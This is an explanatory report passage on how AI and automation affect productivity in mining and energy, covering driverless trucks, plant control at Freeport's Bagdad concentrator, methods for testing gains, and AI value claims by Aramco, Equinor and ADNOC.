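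Distance travelled measures how much the trains are used, but assessing productivity would require comparing tonnes delivered per train or per day. When the system started, Rio Tinto described "significant potential to improve productivity" through more flexible scheduling and fewer bottlenecks. A small improvement could raise output at all the mines if rail was holding them back, but if the ports were the limit, running more trains would only shift the delay there.

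Automated drills bore the holes for explosives. The work is repetitive and needs precision, and well-placed holes can help break the rock into pieces that are easier to load and crush. Rio Tinto has nearly 40 of these drills in the Pilbara, and controllers in Perth guide them, according to the BBC. The company told Mining Magazine that each automated drill at its West Angelas mine worked an average of 1,000 hours more than a conventional drill. As with the trucks, the extra hours raise production only if the mine was short of blasted rock.

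The number of these drills is still small. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 426 at surface mines worldwide, including 166 in Australia and 58 in Chile. Fortescue has the most, followed by BHP.

### Fewer drivers, more technicians

A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers, because people work in shifts and take days off. At Yimin, four teams of drivers worked around the clock before automation, according to Mining Technology. At that rate, the 100 electric trucks replace about 400 driving jobs.

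The number of workers falls by less than that, because people still have to supervise the trucks, update the maps, and maintain the sensors and the radio network. For example, a hypothetical mine with 1,000 workers employs 200 drivers for 50 trucks. It replaces the drivers with automated trucks and hires 60 controllers and technicians, leaving 860 workers. If production stays the same, output per worker rises by 16 percent. If production also rises by 5 percent, as in the plant example, the increase is 22 percent.

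The measured gain depends on who employs the new staff. If the truck manufacturer supplies the 60 technicians under a service contract, the mine has 800 workers on its payroll and can report a 31 percent increase in output per worker, though the same people do the same work either way. The contract fee would reduce the mine's value added, which is one reason to measure productivity by value added rather than tonnes. These figures don't cover what happens to the displaced drivers, some of whom may find no other work near the mine.

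### Safety

Safety and cost are both reasons to use driverless trucks. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) describes haul roads as combining heavy vehicles, blind spots and tired drivers. A driverless truck has no one in the cab who could be injured. But people still use the same roads in maintenance vehicles and pick-ups, so automation changes the risk to them without removing it.

Rio Tinto reported no injuries attributable to its driverless trucks between 2008 and early 2018. Chen and colleagues report that YuGong trucks covered 4.1 million km at more than 30 mines without a major accident. Both records are encouraging, but serious accidents are rare even with human drivers. By a standard statistical rule, 4.1 million km without a major accident is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7 major accidents per million km. To show that driverless trucks are safer, researchers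 would need the accident rate of human-driven trucks on similar roads.

One simulation, described by Singh, compares collisions with human drivers and with autonomous trucks at an open pit during the morning shift, using US mine accident records. The estimated collision probability was 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with a fully autonomous fleet, a reduction of 92 percent. The result depends heavily on assumptions about how rarely autonomous trucks fail, and no field data confirm it. In the model, collision risk was greatest at intersections, and inexperienced drivers on early shifts were the most vulnerable. If that is right, a mine could prevent some collisions by improving intersections and training, without automating its trucks.

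Better safety can raise output a little, because a serious accident may stop work for hours or days. Most of its value is in preventing deaths and injuries, which productivity statistics don't include.

### Where the trucks are

In May 2023, Australia had 975 of the world's nearly 1,600 driverless trucks at surface mines, according to S&P Global (2023). China has since overtaken Australia by a wide margin. The figures below come from GlobalData, some of them as reported by Mining Technology and Singh. The 2026 total includes trucks that are ready for autonomous operation but still have drivers.

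| July of each year | World | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The world's fleet of driverless mining trucks grew by 48 percent in the year to July 2026, but by only 6 percent outside China. Australia (1,024 trucks in July 2025), Canada (344) and Chile (208) have the largest fleets after China's.

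Suppliers' figures suggest the total may be higher. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in April 2026. The Chinese company EACON reports delivering more than 3,000, according to Skillings, and its competitor CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 by August, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*. Together, these come to about 5,900, more than GlobalData's worldwide count, even without Caterpillar and other suppliers. Some delivered trucks may not be in use, which could explain part of the difference. An official of China's coal industry association expects the country to have more than 10,000 driverless trucks by 2026 or 2027, according to Zhang of the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

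China's share of the rock moved is probably smaller than its share of the trucks. Komatsu's 1,000th truck carries 290 tonnes, more than three times the load of an electric truck at Yimin. Even so, most of the recent growth has been in China, which is not a resource-exporting economy.

Automation has reached only a few of the countries that depend on resource exports. According to Mining Technology, five countries (China, Australia, Canada, Chile and Brazil) have more than 90 percent of the world's autonomous and remote-controlled mining equipment, and ten mines have 30 percent of it.

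## How does AI run a mineral processing plant, and how much more metal does it yield?

In a mineral processing plant, AI mostly adjusts settings, such as how fast ore enters a mill, how much air bubbles through a tank and how acidic the water is. A small improvement can save metal that would otherwise leave with the waste. In the best-known case, a copper mine in Arizona, the evidence is a comparison of one quarter with the next. Evidence from processing plants ought to be better than evidence for driverless trucks, because operators can switch the software off for a day and compare the results.

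### From rock to concentrate

A concentrator is a plant that turns copper ore into concentrate. The one at Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad mine in Arizona takes in rock that is around 0.4 percent copper and produces a powder that is 25 percent copper, according to McKinsey's *Inside a mining company's AI transformation*. More than 98 percent of the rock ends up as waste, known as tailings.

Crushers first break the rock into pieces small enough for the mill, and conveyor belts carry them to a stockpile, which keeps the mill supplied when trucks are late. In the mill, large rotating drums tumble the ore with water and usually steel balls until it is as fine as sand or finer, which takes longer for hard ore. Grinding frees the copper minerals from the worthless rock around them.

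The next stage, flotation, separates the copper minerals from the worthless rock. Operators add chemicals that make the copper minerals repel water, then blow air through the mixture. The minerals stick to the bubbles and rise into a froth that spills over the edge of the tank. Skimming off more froth recovers more copper but also collects more rock, which makes the concentrate poorer. Finally, the solids sink in wide settling tanks called thickeners, and the plant reuses the water.

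| Stage | What varies | What instruments measure | What operators can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing | Rock size and hardness | Motor power, rock size, stockpile level | Feed rate, gap between the crushing surfaces |
| Grinding | Hardness and size of the feed | Mill power and weight, particle size | Ore feed, water, sometimes mill speed |
| Flotation | Mineral types, particle size | Froth level and appearance, acidity, copper content | Air, froth depth, chemicals |
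| Thickening | Fineness, clay content | Density, clarity of the water | Settling chemicals, pumping rate |

A change at one stage affects the others. Finer grinding frees more copper, but very fine particles settle slowly, so the thickeners recover less water. At a desert mine, a water shortage can limit how much ore the mill can process. In *AI-ready digital twin for mineral processing plants* (2026), the engineer Osvaldo Bascur describes a simulated copy of a plant that links grinding, flotation, thickening and water recovery. He argues that copper plants have enough data, and that the main technical obstacle is turning sensor readings, laboratory results and operating records into information that staff can trust. Optimising several stages together is still more of an aim than an established practice. Caers lists it among the industry's opportunities in *Why AI will change how we find,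 mine and process critical minerals*.

### From simple feedback to AI

Simple feedback loops do most of the minute-to-minute work. A sensor measures the level in a flotation tank, for example, and a controller compares it with the set point, the target value. The difference between them is the error. The standard type of controller, known as PID, calculates its response from three terms:

valve adjustment = a × error + b × accumulated error + c × rate of change of the error

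The first term responds to the present error, the second removes an error that persists, and the third dampens sudden swings. Engineers choose the constants a, b and c. Each loop uses one measurement to adjust one setting, without accounting for how the adjustment affects the next tank.

Advanced process control coordinates many of these loops, using a model of how the plant responds. Every minute or so, it reads the sensors, predicts what would happen over the next half hour under different adjustments, and picks the best sequence. It makes only the first adjustment in that sequence, then starts again with new readings. A typical controller minimises this sum over the period it predicts:

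sum of [(predicted value – set point)² + w × (adjustment)²]

The weight w discourages abrupt changes. The controller also rejects any sequence that would break a limit, such as the maximum power of a motor.

Steadier operation lets a plant run closer to its limits. Suppose a mill's motor shuts down above 20 megawatts and its power swings by 1 megawatt in either direction, so operators have to keep the average at 19. If better control, with or without machine learning, halves the swings, they can raise the average to 19.5, which allows about 2.6 percent more grinding.

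Machine learning helps when a plant cannot measure something quickly. A laboratory may take hours to report the copper content of a sample. Engineers can train software on past images of the flotation froth, paired with laboratory results, to estimate the copper content within seconds. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) explains that flotation suits this method because a programmer would struggle to write rules for interpreting froth, and because a plant has so many tanks that it can tolerate errors in individual estimates. A conventional controller, chosen separately from the machine learning, then acts on the estimates.

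The paper also assumes that plant conditions are statistically stable, so that past data represent the future, and that changing the set points will deal with different minerals. These assumptions may hold for months but are doubtful over the life of a mine. Software trained on ore from one part of the pit may give biased estimates when mining moves to another part, and the same bias would affect every tank.

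### Choosing the set points

Feedback loops and advanced process control hold a plant at its set points. Someone still has to decide what the set points should be, and this is where AI recommendations come in. The software searches for the settings that give the highest value of:

profit per hour = P × T × G × R – C

P is the price of a tonne of copper, T is throughput in tonnes of ore per hour, G is the ore grade, R is recovery, and C is the hourly cost of mining and processing the ore. The settings also have to respect several limits:

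- mill power ≤ the motor's maximum
- copper content of the concentrate ≥ the smelter's minimum
- water use ≤ the available supply
- tank levels within their safe range

The problem is hard because the terms depend on each other. Pushing more ore through a mill leaves less time to grind it, so the particles come out coarser and flotation recovers a smaller share of the copper.

A plant that treats 100,000 tonnes of ore a day at a grade of 0.6 percent copper takes in 600 tonnes of copper a day. It recovers 510 tonnes at 85 percent recovery and 516 tonnes at 86 percent. The table compares this improvement with a 5 percent increase in throughput. The assumed copper price is $10,000 a tonne, and the assumed cost of each extra tonne of ore is $25. The $25 is half the average cost in the earlier examples, because many of a mine's costs don't rise with throughput.

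| Change | Copper per day | Extra sales per day | Extra cost per day | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (85% recovery) | 510 tonnes | – | – | – |
| Recovery rises to 86% | 516 tonnes | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| 5% more ore, recovery stays at 85% | 535.5 tonnes | $255,000 | $125,000 | $130,000 |
| 5% more ore, recovery falls to 84% | 529.2 tonnes | $192,000 | $125,000 | $67,000 |
| 5% more ore, recovery falls to 83% | 522.9 tonnes | $129,000 | $125,000 | $4,000 |

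The extra throughput adds over four times as much copper as the extra point of recovery, but only about twice as much profit. If recovery falls by two points as throughput rises, nearly all of that added profit disappears, even though the plant still produces 2.5 percent more copper. A manager whose bonus depends on tonnes would still raise throughput in that case, as would software set to maximise copper instead of profit.

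Higher throughput mostly brings a country's metal production forward, because the mine runs out of ore sooner. Higher recovery increases the total amount of metal the country gets from the deposit.

An extra percentage point of recovery raises sales by 1.2 percent. For the mine in the earlier examples, which sells $100 million of copper and buys $40 million of supplies, this would raise both value added and multifactor productivity by about 2 percent if the mine needed no more supplies, workers or equipment. That would offset less than a year of ore depletion at the long-run Australian rate of about 2.5 percent a year.

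### How to test a gain

Recovery is difficult to measure precisely, because plants have to calculate it from samples. The usual formula uses the copper content of the ore (f), the concentrate (c) and the tailings (t):

R = c × (f – t) ÷ [f × (c – t)]

If the ore contains 0.6 percent copper and the concentrate contains 25 percent, recovery is 85 percent when the tailings contain 0.092 percent copper and 86 percent when they contain 0.086 percent. That one-point gain is worth about $22 million a year in the example above, but it reduces the copper in each tonne of tailings by only about 60 grams. A small but persistent laboratory error could hide a gain of this size or create a false one.

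Changes in the ore cause a bigger problem. Suppose a plant recovers 90 percent of the copper from one type of ore and 80 percent from another. If each type supplies half the copper in the feed, average recovery is 85 percent. The plant then installs AI, and over the following months the first type happens to supply 65 percent of the copper. Average recovery rises to 86.5 percent even if the software does nothing. Comparing recovery before and after installation separately for each ore type would show no gain.

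Alternating periods with the AI on and off gives a much better test. The plant can group days into consecutive pairs and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair uses the AI. Ore tends to be similar on neighbouring days, and the coin toss prevents managers from saving the best ore for the new system. Staff should exclude data from the first hours after each switch, while the plant still contains material processed under the previous setting. They should also decide in advance what counts as success, including limits on cost and concentrate quality.

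A rough formula gives the number of pairs the trial needs:

number of pairs = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the gain the plant wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the differences in recovery between paired days, which measures how much recovery varies for other reasons. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain by the usual statistical standard. If s is 3 percentage points, detecting a one-point gain takes 71 pairs, or almost five months. If matching the ore types more closely cuts s to 1.5 points, 18 pairs are enough, or just over a month. A plant can therefore run a convincing test in a reasonable time, but one week of good results is weak evidence of a gain.

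Such a trial can still give a biased result. Operators who learn from the software may keep using its advice on days when it is off, which makes the measured gain too small. The gain will look too large if the plant runs down its stockpile on AI days and rebuilds it on the others, or if engineers watch the plant more closely when the AI is on.

### What happened at Bagdad

Freeport began the Bagdad project in 2018, after a fall in the copper price made a $200 million expansion of the concentrator look unattractive. McKinsey, which worked on the project and so has an interest in its success, describes in detail how the system works.

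The plant had used one set of permitted ranges for its 42 control settings because staff believed all the ore was of one type. An analysis of three years of sensor data found seven types that behaved differently in the mill. Ore with more iron pyrite, for example, yielded more copper when the water in the flotation tanks was less acidic than the standard range allowed.

The team then used a method called gradient boosting to build a prediction model from thousands of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. Every new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model predicted the plant's performance with 96 percent accuracy, according to McKinsey. A second program, a genetic algorithm, started with many combinations of settings, kept those with the best predicted results, and mixed and altered them to produce new ones. The system issued recommendations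 every 12 hours at first, and later every three hours. Metallurgists decided which recommendations to follow, and by December they were accepting more than 80 percent of them.

A model that predicts output accurately can still recommend the wrong settings. If operators fed the mill faster whenever the ore was soft, the data would link fast feeding with high output, even if the soft ore was the cause. Such a model also has little basis for predicting results outside the range of its data, and Bagdad's largest gain came from a speed that nobody had tried. Only a trial in the plant could show whether the recommendation was right.

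The trial began on 19 October 2018. Many earlier recommendations had brought small gains or none, but the model repeatedly indicated that the mill could take more ore. Staff had resisted because this might shrink the stockpile below its traditional minimum, although no one knew whether the minimum mattered. When they sped up the conveyor belts, copper production immediately rose by 5 percent. Over the whole fourth quarter, the plant treated more than 85,000 tons of ore a day, 10 percent more than in the third quarter, and recovery rose by one percentage point.

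The mill held the higher rate for weeks, which is good evidence that the plant could run faster than its staff believed. The evidence for how much the AI contributed is weaker, because the mine changed several other things at the same time. Crews used more explosives, kept trucks queuing at the crusher, and fed the crusher as much rock as it could take. A team of specialists met every day to look for improvements. McKinsey describes no periods with the system switched off. In its 2019 annual report, Freeport-McMoRan credited a combination of data science, machine learning and "integrated functional teams" with addressing bottlenecks.

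The most valuable lesson was that the minimum stockpile was unnecessary. Once the operators knew this, they could have kept running the mill faster without the software. The recommendations for different ore types are a more lasting use of AI, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the higher speed.

The published figures are not fully consistent. Treating 10 percent more ore with slightly better recovery should produce about 11 percent more copper if the grade stays the same, but McKinsey Quarterly's *Freeport-McMoRan turns data into value* reports an increase of only 5 percent over several months. The ore may have become poorer, or the figures may cover different periods. The two accounts also differ on whether the gains allowed Freeport to avoid most or half of the $200 million planned for expansion. Half seems more plausible, because the expansion would have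 raised production by 20 percent, about twice what the AI project was meant to deliver.

McKinsey expected the gains to add 20 million pounds of copper a year. The International Copper Association's *Freeport McMoRan Looks to the Future with Artificial Intelligence* gives 9,000 tonnes, which is the same amount in different units, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. At the mid-2018 price of $2.75 a pound, that much copper would sell for $55 million.

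Freeport-McMoRan's annual report for 2025 puts the concentrator's design capacity at 77,100 metric tons a day, or about 85,000 US short tons. The 85,000 tons in McKinsey's account are therefore probably short tons, although McKinsey Quarterly calls them metric. Either Freeport raised the official capacity after 2018 to match the new pace, or the plant had been running below its design capacity and the project helped it reach that level.

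Copper output is a less useful measure of the AI's effect. Bagdad produced 146 million pounds in both 2023 and 2024, and 149 million in 2025. At full design capacity, with ore containing 0.4 percent copper and 85 percent recovery, the concentrator alone would produce about 211 million pounds a year. The ore may now be poorer, or the plant may be running below capacity or recovering less copper. Output could have been even lower without the AI, but the annual totals aren't enough to tell.

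Even with better software, Freeport still needed new equipment. In November 2026, it approved a $4.5 billion programme that should more than double Bagdad's mining and milling rates and raise annual production to over 400 million pounds (Smith, 2026, *Freeport Announces Plans to Boost U.S. Copper & Molybdenum Production*). That is roughly $18 per pound of extra annual production. At that rate, adding the 20 million pounds expected from the AI project would cost about $360 million, so even a modest gain from software can be very profitable.

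### Other plants

Freeport extended the system to its other concentrators in the Americas, where it hoped to treat an additional 125,000 metric tons of ore a day and produce 200 million more pounds of copper a year. The plans included Cerro Verde in Peru, which has five times Bagdad's capacity. McKinsey Quarterly says the company achieved most of what it planned, but the article gives no results for individual plants, which would help show whether the gains came from the method rather than from luck or one enthusiastic manager. Engineers could easily reuse about 60 percent of the core code at a new site but had to adapt the rest.

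BHP started a similar project at Escondida in Chile, which produces over a million tonnes of copper a year, according to Microsoft's *BHP unleashes the power of digital at world's largest copper mine*. The system covers the concentrator circuit (Hickman, *BHP deploys Azure, AI and machine learning at world's largest copper mine*). It combines real-time plant data with AI recommendations so that operators can adjust the settings that affect processing and recovery. BHP's announcement (2023) describes what operators would be able to do, so it is evidence of a plan, not of higher yields.

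Escondida is so large that even a small increase in recovery could add a lot of copper. If all of its copper came from concentrators with 85 percent recovery, raising recovery by one percentage point would add nearly 12,000 tonnes a year, worth about $117 million at the average 2025 price. The gain would be smaller if part of the copper came from the acid route, which bypasses flotation.

Consultancies give wide ranges for the gains at other plants. Around 2015, McKinsey's *How digital innovation can improve mining productivity* claimed that advanced analytics could often raise yields of gold, nickel, phosphate and other minerals by 3 to 10 percent within months. A 10 percent improvement would take a plant from 85 to 93.5 percent recovery, which would be remarkable without new equipment. BCG's *Mining and Metals* (2026) reports throughput gains of 2 to 5 percent from coordinating the mine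 with the mill. It also says that mining executives are sceptical of AI because earlier technology delivered less than it promised. Both firms sell this kind of work, and their ranges presumably reflect the more successful projects.

McKinsey's article also compared how fully industries use their equipment, using a measure that combines running time, speed and quality. Crushing and grinding scored 69 percent, against 92 percent for oil refining. The gap suggests that many plants have room to improve, though unpredictable rock accounts for part of it. Better set points can help a mill that runs too slowly but do little for one stopped by a broken part.

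### Software that learns by trial and error

Bagdad's system learned from records of past operation, whereas reinforcement learning software tries an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually favours the actions that score well. Experimenting on a working plant is risky because a bad setting can waste metal or damage a mill. Developers can train the software in a simulation or on past data instead, but its performance then depends on how closely these match the real plant. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) cites studies of crystallisation, plastics production and biological processes, as well as a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning.

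Another difficulty is that operators never know exactly what ore is in the plant. *AI-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty for Mineral Processing Operations* (2025) addresses this by modeling a simplified flotation cell as a partially observable Markov decision process. The software assigns a probability to each possible state of the plant, updates the probabilities after every measurement, and chooses the action with the best expected long-term result.

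For example, suppose that hard and easy ore are equally likely, and that pale froth appears 80 percent of the time with hard ore but 20 percent with easy ore. When the froth turns pale, the probability of hard ore rises from 50 to 80 percent. The software can then calculate whether a longer flotation time is worth the lost throughput, or whether to wait for another measurement. A conventional controller would try to restore its set point even if it no longer suited the ore.

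In the study, predictive control did better than PID control alone, and the paper presents this result as support for treating the task as optimisation. But a simplified cell leaves out many of the difficulties of a real plant, such as faulty sensors and material that circulates between tanks. The paper suggests laboratory-scale flotation experiments as the nearest practical use and says whole processing circuits would need a new mathematical formulation.

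Language-model agents, which can read documents and use software tools, seem better suited to supporting a mill's control system than to controlling the mill directly. At Bagdad, metallurgists typed notes explaining why they had rejected a recommendation, and the team reviewed the notes daily. An agent could plausibly sort such notes, compare them with sensor records and flag instruments that need repair. This would address the shortage of reliable information that Bascur describes.

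### Fifteen of nineteen companies

Of 19 large mining companies that McKinsey tracks, 15 reported financial gains from AI in the third quarter of 2026, up to 11 September, according to Lazenby (2026) in *Mining Forum*. An earlier count found only four.

The increase shows that AI has become common enough, or attractive enough to investors, for companies to report benefits from it. It doesn't show how large the gains are, because a company counts as one of the 15 whether AI saved it a few million dollars or hundreds of millions. The savings may also come from maintenance or purchasing instead of higher metal yields, and companies have more reason to announce successful projects than failed ones. These companies could have made real gains even while productivity stagnated, as McKinsey reported in October 2026, if the gains were too small to outweigh poorer ore and rising capital costs.

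BHP expected its more than 200 digital initiatives to add almost $500 million to annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by the end of its 2026 financial year, and $650 million by the end of the next, according to Miningmx's *How mining giants are using AI to speed up exploration* (2026). These are forecasts, and some of the initiatives may not involve AI. In one of BHP's examples, an AI system that detects spilled material at a mine in Western Australia halved downtime and raised loading capacity by about 180,000 tons a year. But as with faster trucks, extra loading capacity increases sales only if the rest of the mine and the railway can handle the ore.

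Earnings also rise with the copper price, so a company could report a larger gain from AI even if its plants recovered no more metal than before.

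## What has AI done for oil, gas and electricity production?

Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, estimates that AI contributed $2.6 billion to its business in 2025, about five times what BHP expects from all its digital projects in a year. But AI seems to be worth only around half a percent of sales at Aramco, Norway's Equinor and probably ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. The companies calculate these figures themselves.

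### Finding oil and choosing where to drill

To look for oil under the seabed, companies send sound pulses from a ship into the rock and record the echoes. Geologists then trace rock layers and faults in the resulting seismic images. Software trained on images that geologists have already marked can do much of the tracing. Equinor (2026) reports that its tool lets staff interpret ten times as much data, and that they used it to cover 2 million square kilometres in 2025.

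Faster interpretation saves staff time, but wells cost far more than geologists. The larger benefit would come from drilling fewer dry wells:

cost of a discovery = cost of an exploration well ÷ share of wells that find oil

If a well costs $100 million and one in four finds oil, each discovery costs $400 million on average. Raising the success rate from 25 to 30 percent would cut that to $333 million. Equinor's announcement gives no success rates, so the tenfold increase is evidence that the work is faster, but not that it leads to more oil.

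After a discovery, engineers decide where to put the production wells. Software can generate thousands of layouts and rank them by cost and expected output, and the engineers then study the best ones. For the third phase of Johan Sverdrup, a large North Sea field, AI found a layout nobody had considered and saved the field's owners $12 million, according to Equinor. The phase should add 40 to 50 million barrels to what the field can produce (Equinor (2025)), so the saving is 24 to 30 cents a barrel.

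### Steering the drill

Many modern wells turn sideways and run through a layer of oil-bearing rock that may be only a few metres thick. Instruments near the drill bit measure properties that differ between rock types, such as electrical resistance. Steering software compares the readings with a model of the layers, corrects the model and recommends whether to aim higher or lower.

Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* credits its AI steering system with increasing contact between well and reservoir by about 10 percent and cutting average drilling time by two days per well. If a rig costs $100,000 a day, that would save $200,000 per well. The extra contact could be worth more. If output rose in proportion to contact, 91 wells could produce as much as 100 did before. But Aramco does not describe the wells it used for comparison, and easier rock or more experienced crews could account for some of the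 improvement.

### Predicting equipment failure

An offshore platform depends on compressors, pumps and turbines, and production can stop if one of them fails. Prediction software learns how the temperature, pressure and vibration of a healthy machine vary together. It estimates what each reading should be and raises an alarm when the measured value drifts from the estimate.

Equinor monitors more than 700 machines in this way, with 24,000 sensors, and values the benefit at $120 million since 2020. That is roughly $20 million a year, or $29,000 a year per machine. Equinor aims to produce about 1.2 million barrels a day in Norway, counting gas by its energy content. At $70 a barrel, the annual benefit equals the value of less than six hours of that production.

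The net gain from such a system depends on its mistakes as well as its successes:

net gain = (hours of stoppage avoided – hours lost to false alarms) × value of hourly output – cost of inspections and software

Suppose a platform produces 2,000 barrels an hour, worth $140,000, and relies on a compressor that breaks down twice a year. Each breakdown stops production for 48 hours. The software detects one of the two faults early, so the crew can replace the worn part in a planned 12-hour stop, which saves 36 hours of production. The software also raises nine false alarms. The crew inspects the compressor after each of the ten alarms and, for two of the false ones, stops production for four hours to look inside.

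| Item | Calculation | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppage avoided | 36 hours × $140,000 | +$5.04 million |
| Stops after false alarms | 8 hours × $140,000 | –$1.12 million |
| Inspections | 10 × $50,000 | –$0.50 million |
| Software and sensors | assumed | –$0.40 million |
| Net gain | | +$3.02 million |

If the crew stopped production after each of the nine false alarms, it would lose 36 hours, as many as the software saved, and the software would cost more than it earned.

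False alarms are hard to avoid because failures are rare. Suppose 35 of 700 machines develop a fault each year, and the software checks every machine weekly. If it wrongly raises an alarm in 1 percent of checks, it produces about 364 false alarms a year. Even if it catches 28 of the 35 faults, only 7 percent of its alarms are real. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, 43 percent would be real.

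The calculation for the platform also treats oil not produced today as lost, although it is still underground. If the platform can produce that oil ten years later and the company discounts future income by 8 percent a year, the delay costs 54 percent of the oil's value. The net gain then falls from $3.0 million to $1.2 million. Equinor has not published enough detail to show how it values delayed production or whether it subtracts the cost of false alarms.

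### Tuning refineries, power stations and grids

A refinery can buy different kinds of crude oil and vary how much petrol, diesel and jet fuel it makes. Planners have long used linear programming, a mathematical method from the 1940s, to find the most profitable combination that the equipment and fuel standards allow. Aramco has connected all its refineries and related plants in Saudi Arabia through one such model. The company can then accept a lower profit at one plant when the change adds more profit at another.

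Aramco lists this model among its AI solutions. But linear programming does not learn from data, so on its own it would not meet the US Census Bureau's definition of AI. If Aramco includes the model's savings in its AI total, part of that total comes from better use of conventional software.

In power stations, the main gain comes from saving fuel. A plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 2.4 percent less fuel for the same output if its efficiency rises to 41 percent. AI can find better settings, as in a mineral processing plant, and forecast demand, wind and sunshine so that operators run plants less often at inefficient partial loads.

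AI can help grid operators send more electricity through existing lines. Current heats a wire, and a wire that gets too hot sags dangerously. Operators traditionally set a fixed limit on current that is safe in hot, still weather. Dynamic line rating raises the limit when wind or cold air cools the wire. Lines can then typically carry 20 to 30 percent more for about 90 percent of the year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The method works without AI, which mainly helps operators decide how to use the extra capacity.

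Grid operators are cautious about using AI in live operations because a mistake can black out a region. The IEA surveyed operators from 13 countries and found that nearly 70 percent used AI to plan maintenance and operations, but only 23 percent used it in real time. Many utilities also have a financial reason to prefer new power lines to better software. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) explains that regulators often let them earn a fixed return on what they invest in physical equipment.

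### The savings that oil companies report

The three companies define their gains differently. The shares in this table for Aramco come from its accounts. Those for Equinor and ADNOC are rough estimates that assume Equinor sells 1.2 million barrels a day at $70 and ADNOC sold 3 million a day at $80.

| Company and year | Stated gain from AI | What the company counts | Share of sales | Outside check |
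|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor, 2025 | $130 million | "Value creation and savings" for Equinor and its partners | about 0.4% | None mentioned |
| Aramco, 2025 | $2.6 billion | Costs avoided and revenue added by its own technologies | 0.6% (1.0% of operating costs) | "Third-party verified" method |
| ADNOC, 2023 | $500 million | "Additional value", not defined | about 0.6% | None mentioned |

Aramco has the clearest definition. Its measure, Technology Realized Value, covers spending avoided and revenue gained compared with a "business baseline". The total for 2025 was $5.3 billion, about half of it from AI. Aramco does not name the verifier alongside the figures or say whether the verifier checked the totals as well as the method. The baseline matters a great deal because a company can claim a larger saving by assuming it would otherwise have spent more.

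The measure has also grown quickly. In Aramco's *CEO At WEF* (2026), chief executive Amin Nasser recalls earlier annual totals of $200 million to $300 million. The total reached $2.0 billion in 2023 and $4.0 billion in 2024. Aramco put many more tools into use, but it may also have begun to count more of their benefits.

Annual totals like these can overstate productivity growth, because a tool that saves $100 million every year raises productivity only once, when the company introduces it. If Aramco counts continuing savings again each year and AI produced half of the 2024 total, AI's contribution rose by about $0.6 billion in 2025, or 0.1 percent of revenue.

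ADNOC's $500 million figure is the hardest to interpret because it covers more than 30 AI tools, used for everything from field operations to corporate decisions (Reuters, *ADNOC says AI added $500 million of extra value in 2023*, 2024). Some of the gain may therefore come from office work. More recent figures cover only parts of the group. Borouge, its plastics affiliate, reported $307 million from a programme that combines AI with other technology (UrduPoint, *ADNOC Listed Companies Harness AI To Accelerate Growth, Deliver Long-term Value*). ADNOC also forecasts that AI will cut energy use by 5 to 10 percent at pilot sites.

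ADNOC's contracts give some idea of the costs. It is paying $340 million over three years for AI in exploration and production (JPT's *AIQ Announces $340 Million Contract From ADNOC for Deployment of Agentic AI*). ADNOC partly owns the supplier, AIQ. Another contract, worth up to $920 million, covers sensors and remotely operated equipment at three onshore fields (Rigzone's *ADNOC, AIQ Complete Trial Phase of Agentic AI Solution*). If that equipment lasts ten years, the two contracts cost about $205 million a year. This spending is meant to produce gains after 2023, but costs on this scale would reduce a gain of $500 million to less than $300 million.

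Equinor says it mainly uses "traditional" machine learning on its operating data, so these savings are a poor guide to what newer AI agents could do. Agents would still face the same limits on how much oil a field can produce.

### The IEA's estimates

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications, if widely adopted, could by 2035 cut the cost of finding, developing and running a new deepwater oil field by up to 10 percent. Its example is a field with 25 million barrels, which today would cost about $10 a barrel to develop and $15 a barrel to operate. The saving would be up to about $2.50 a barrel, not counting exploration.

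That is far more than companies report today. Equinor's stated gain is about 30 cents per barrel of its Norwegian production, and Aramco's is about 55 cents per barrel, including gains in refining. The comparison is uneven because a new field can have the right sensors and data links from the start, while older platforms may need expensive upgrades. The IEA also assumes that companies overcome most current obstacles to adoption, so its estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

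The IEA estimates that AI could save power stations up to $110 billion a year worldwide. About $40 billion would come from cheaper operation and maintenance, $40 billion from using less fuel, and $35 billion from keeping plants open four years longer. The operation and maintenance figure looks too high. The IEA describes it as a 10 percent saving, but assumes that AI saves 5 percent of fixed costs, which make up 80 percent of the total, and 10 percent of the rest. Those assumptions give a saving of 6 percent, or about $24 billion, which would reduce the overall saving to roughly $100 billion.

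The estimates also scale up results from individual projects, probably the more successful ones. In its 2026 update, the IEA acknowledges that most successes so far have been individual case studies rather than system-wide deployments. It estimates that AI could save about 13.5 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 percent of the world's current consumption.

### How well drilling firms learn from data

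Independent evidence on AI's effect in oil fields is scarce, but an academic study shows how much money companies could make by using data better. *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms* (Covert, 2015) examined 4,408 wells that 82 companies drilled in North Dakota's Bakken shale between 2005 and 2012. The oil there flows only after fracking, in which crews pump water, sand and chemicals into the well to crack the rock. More sand and water can release more oil, but they are expensive, and the best amounts vary from place to place.

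Covert used the records to estimate how location, sand and water affected each well's output, then calculated the amounts of sand and water that would have made the most profit. Companies earned only about 20 percent of the possible profit in the early years, but about 60 percent by 2012, because they chose better amounts of sand and water. Companies with more experience did not get more oil from the same inputs.

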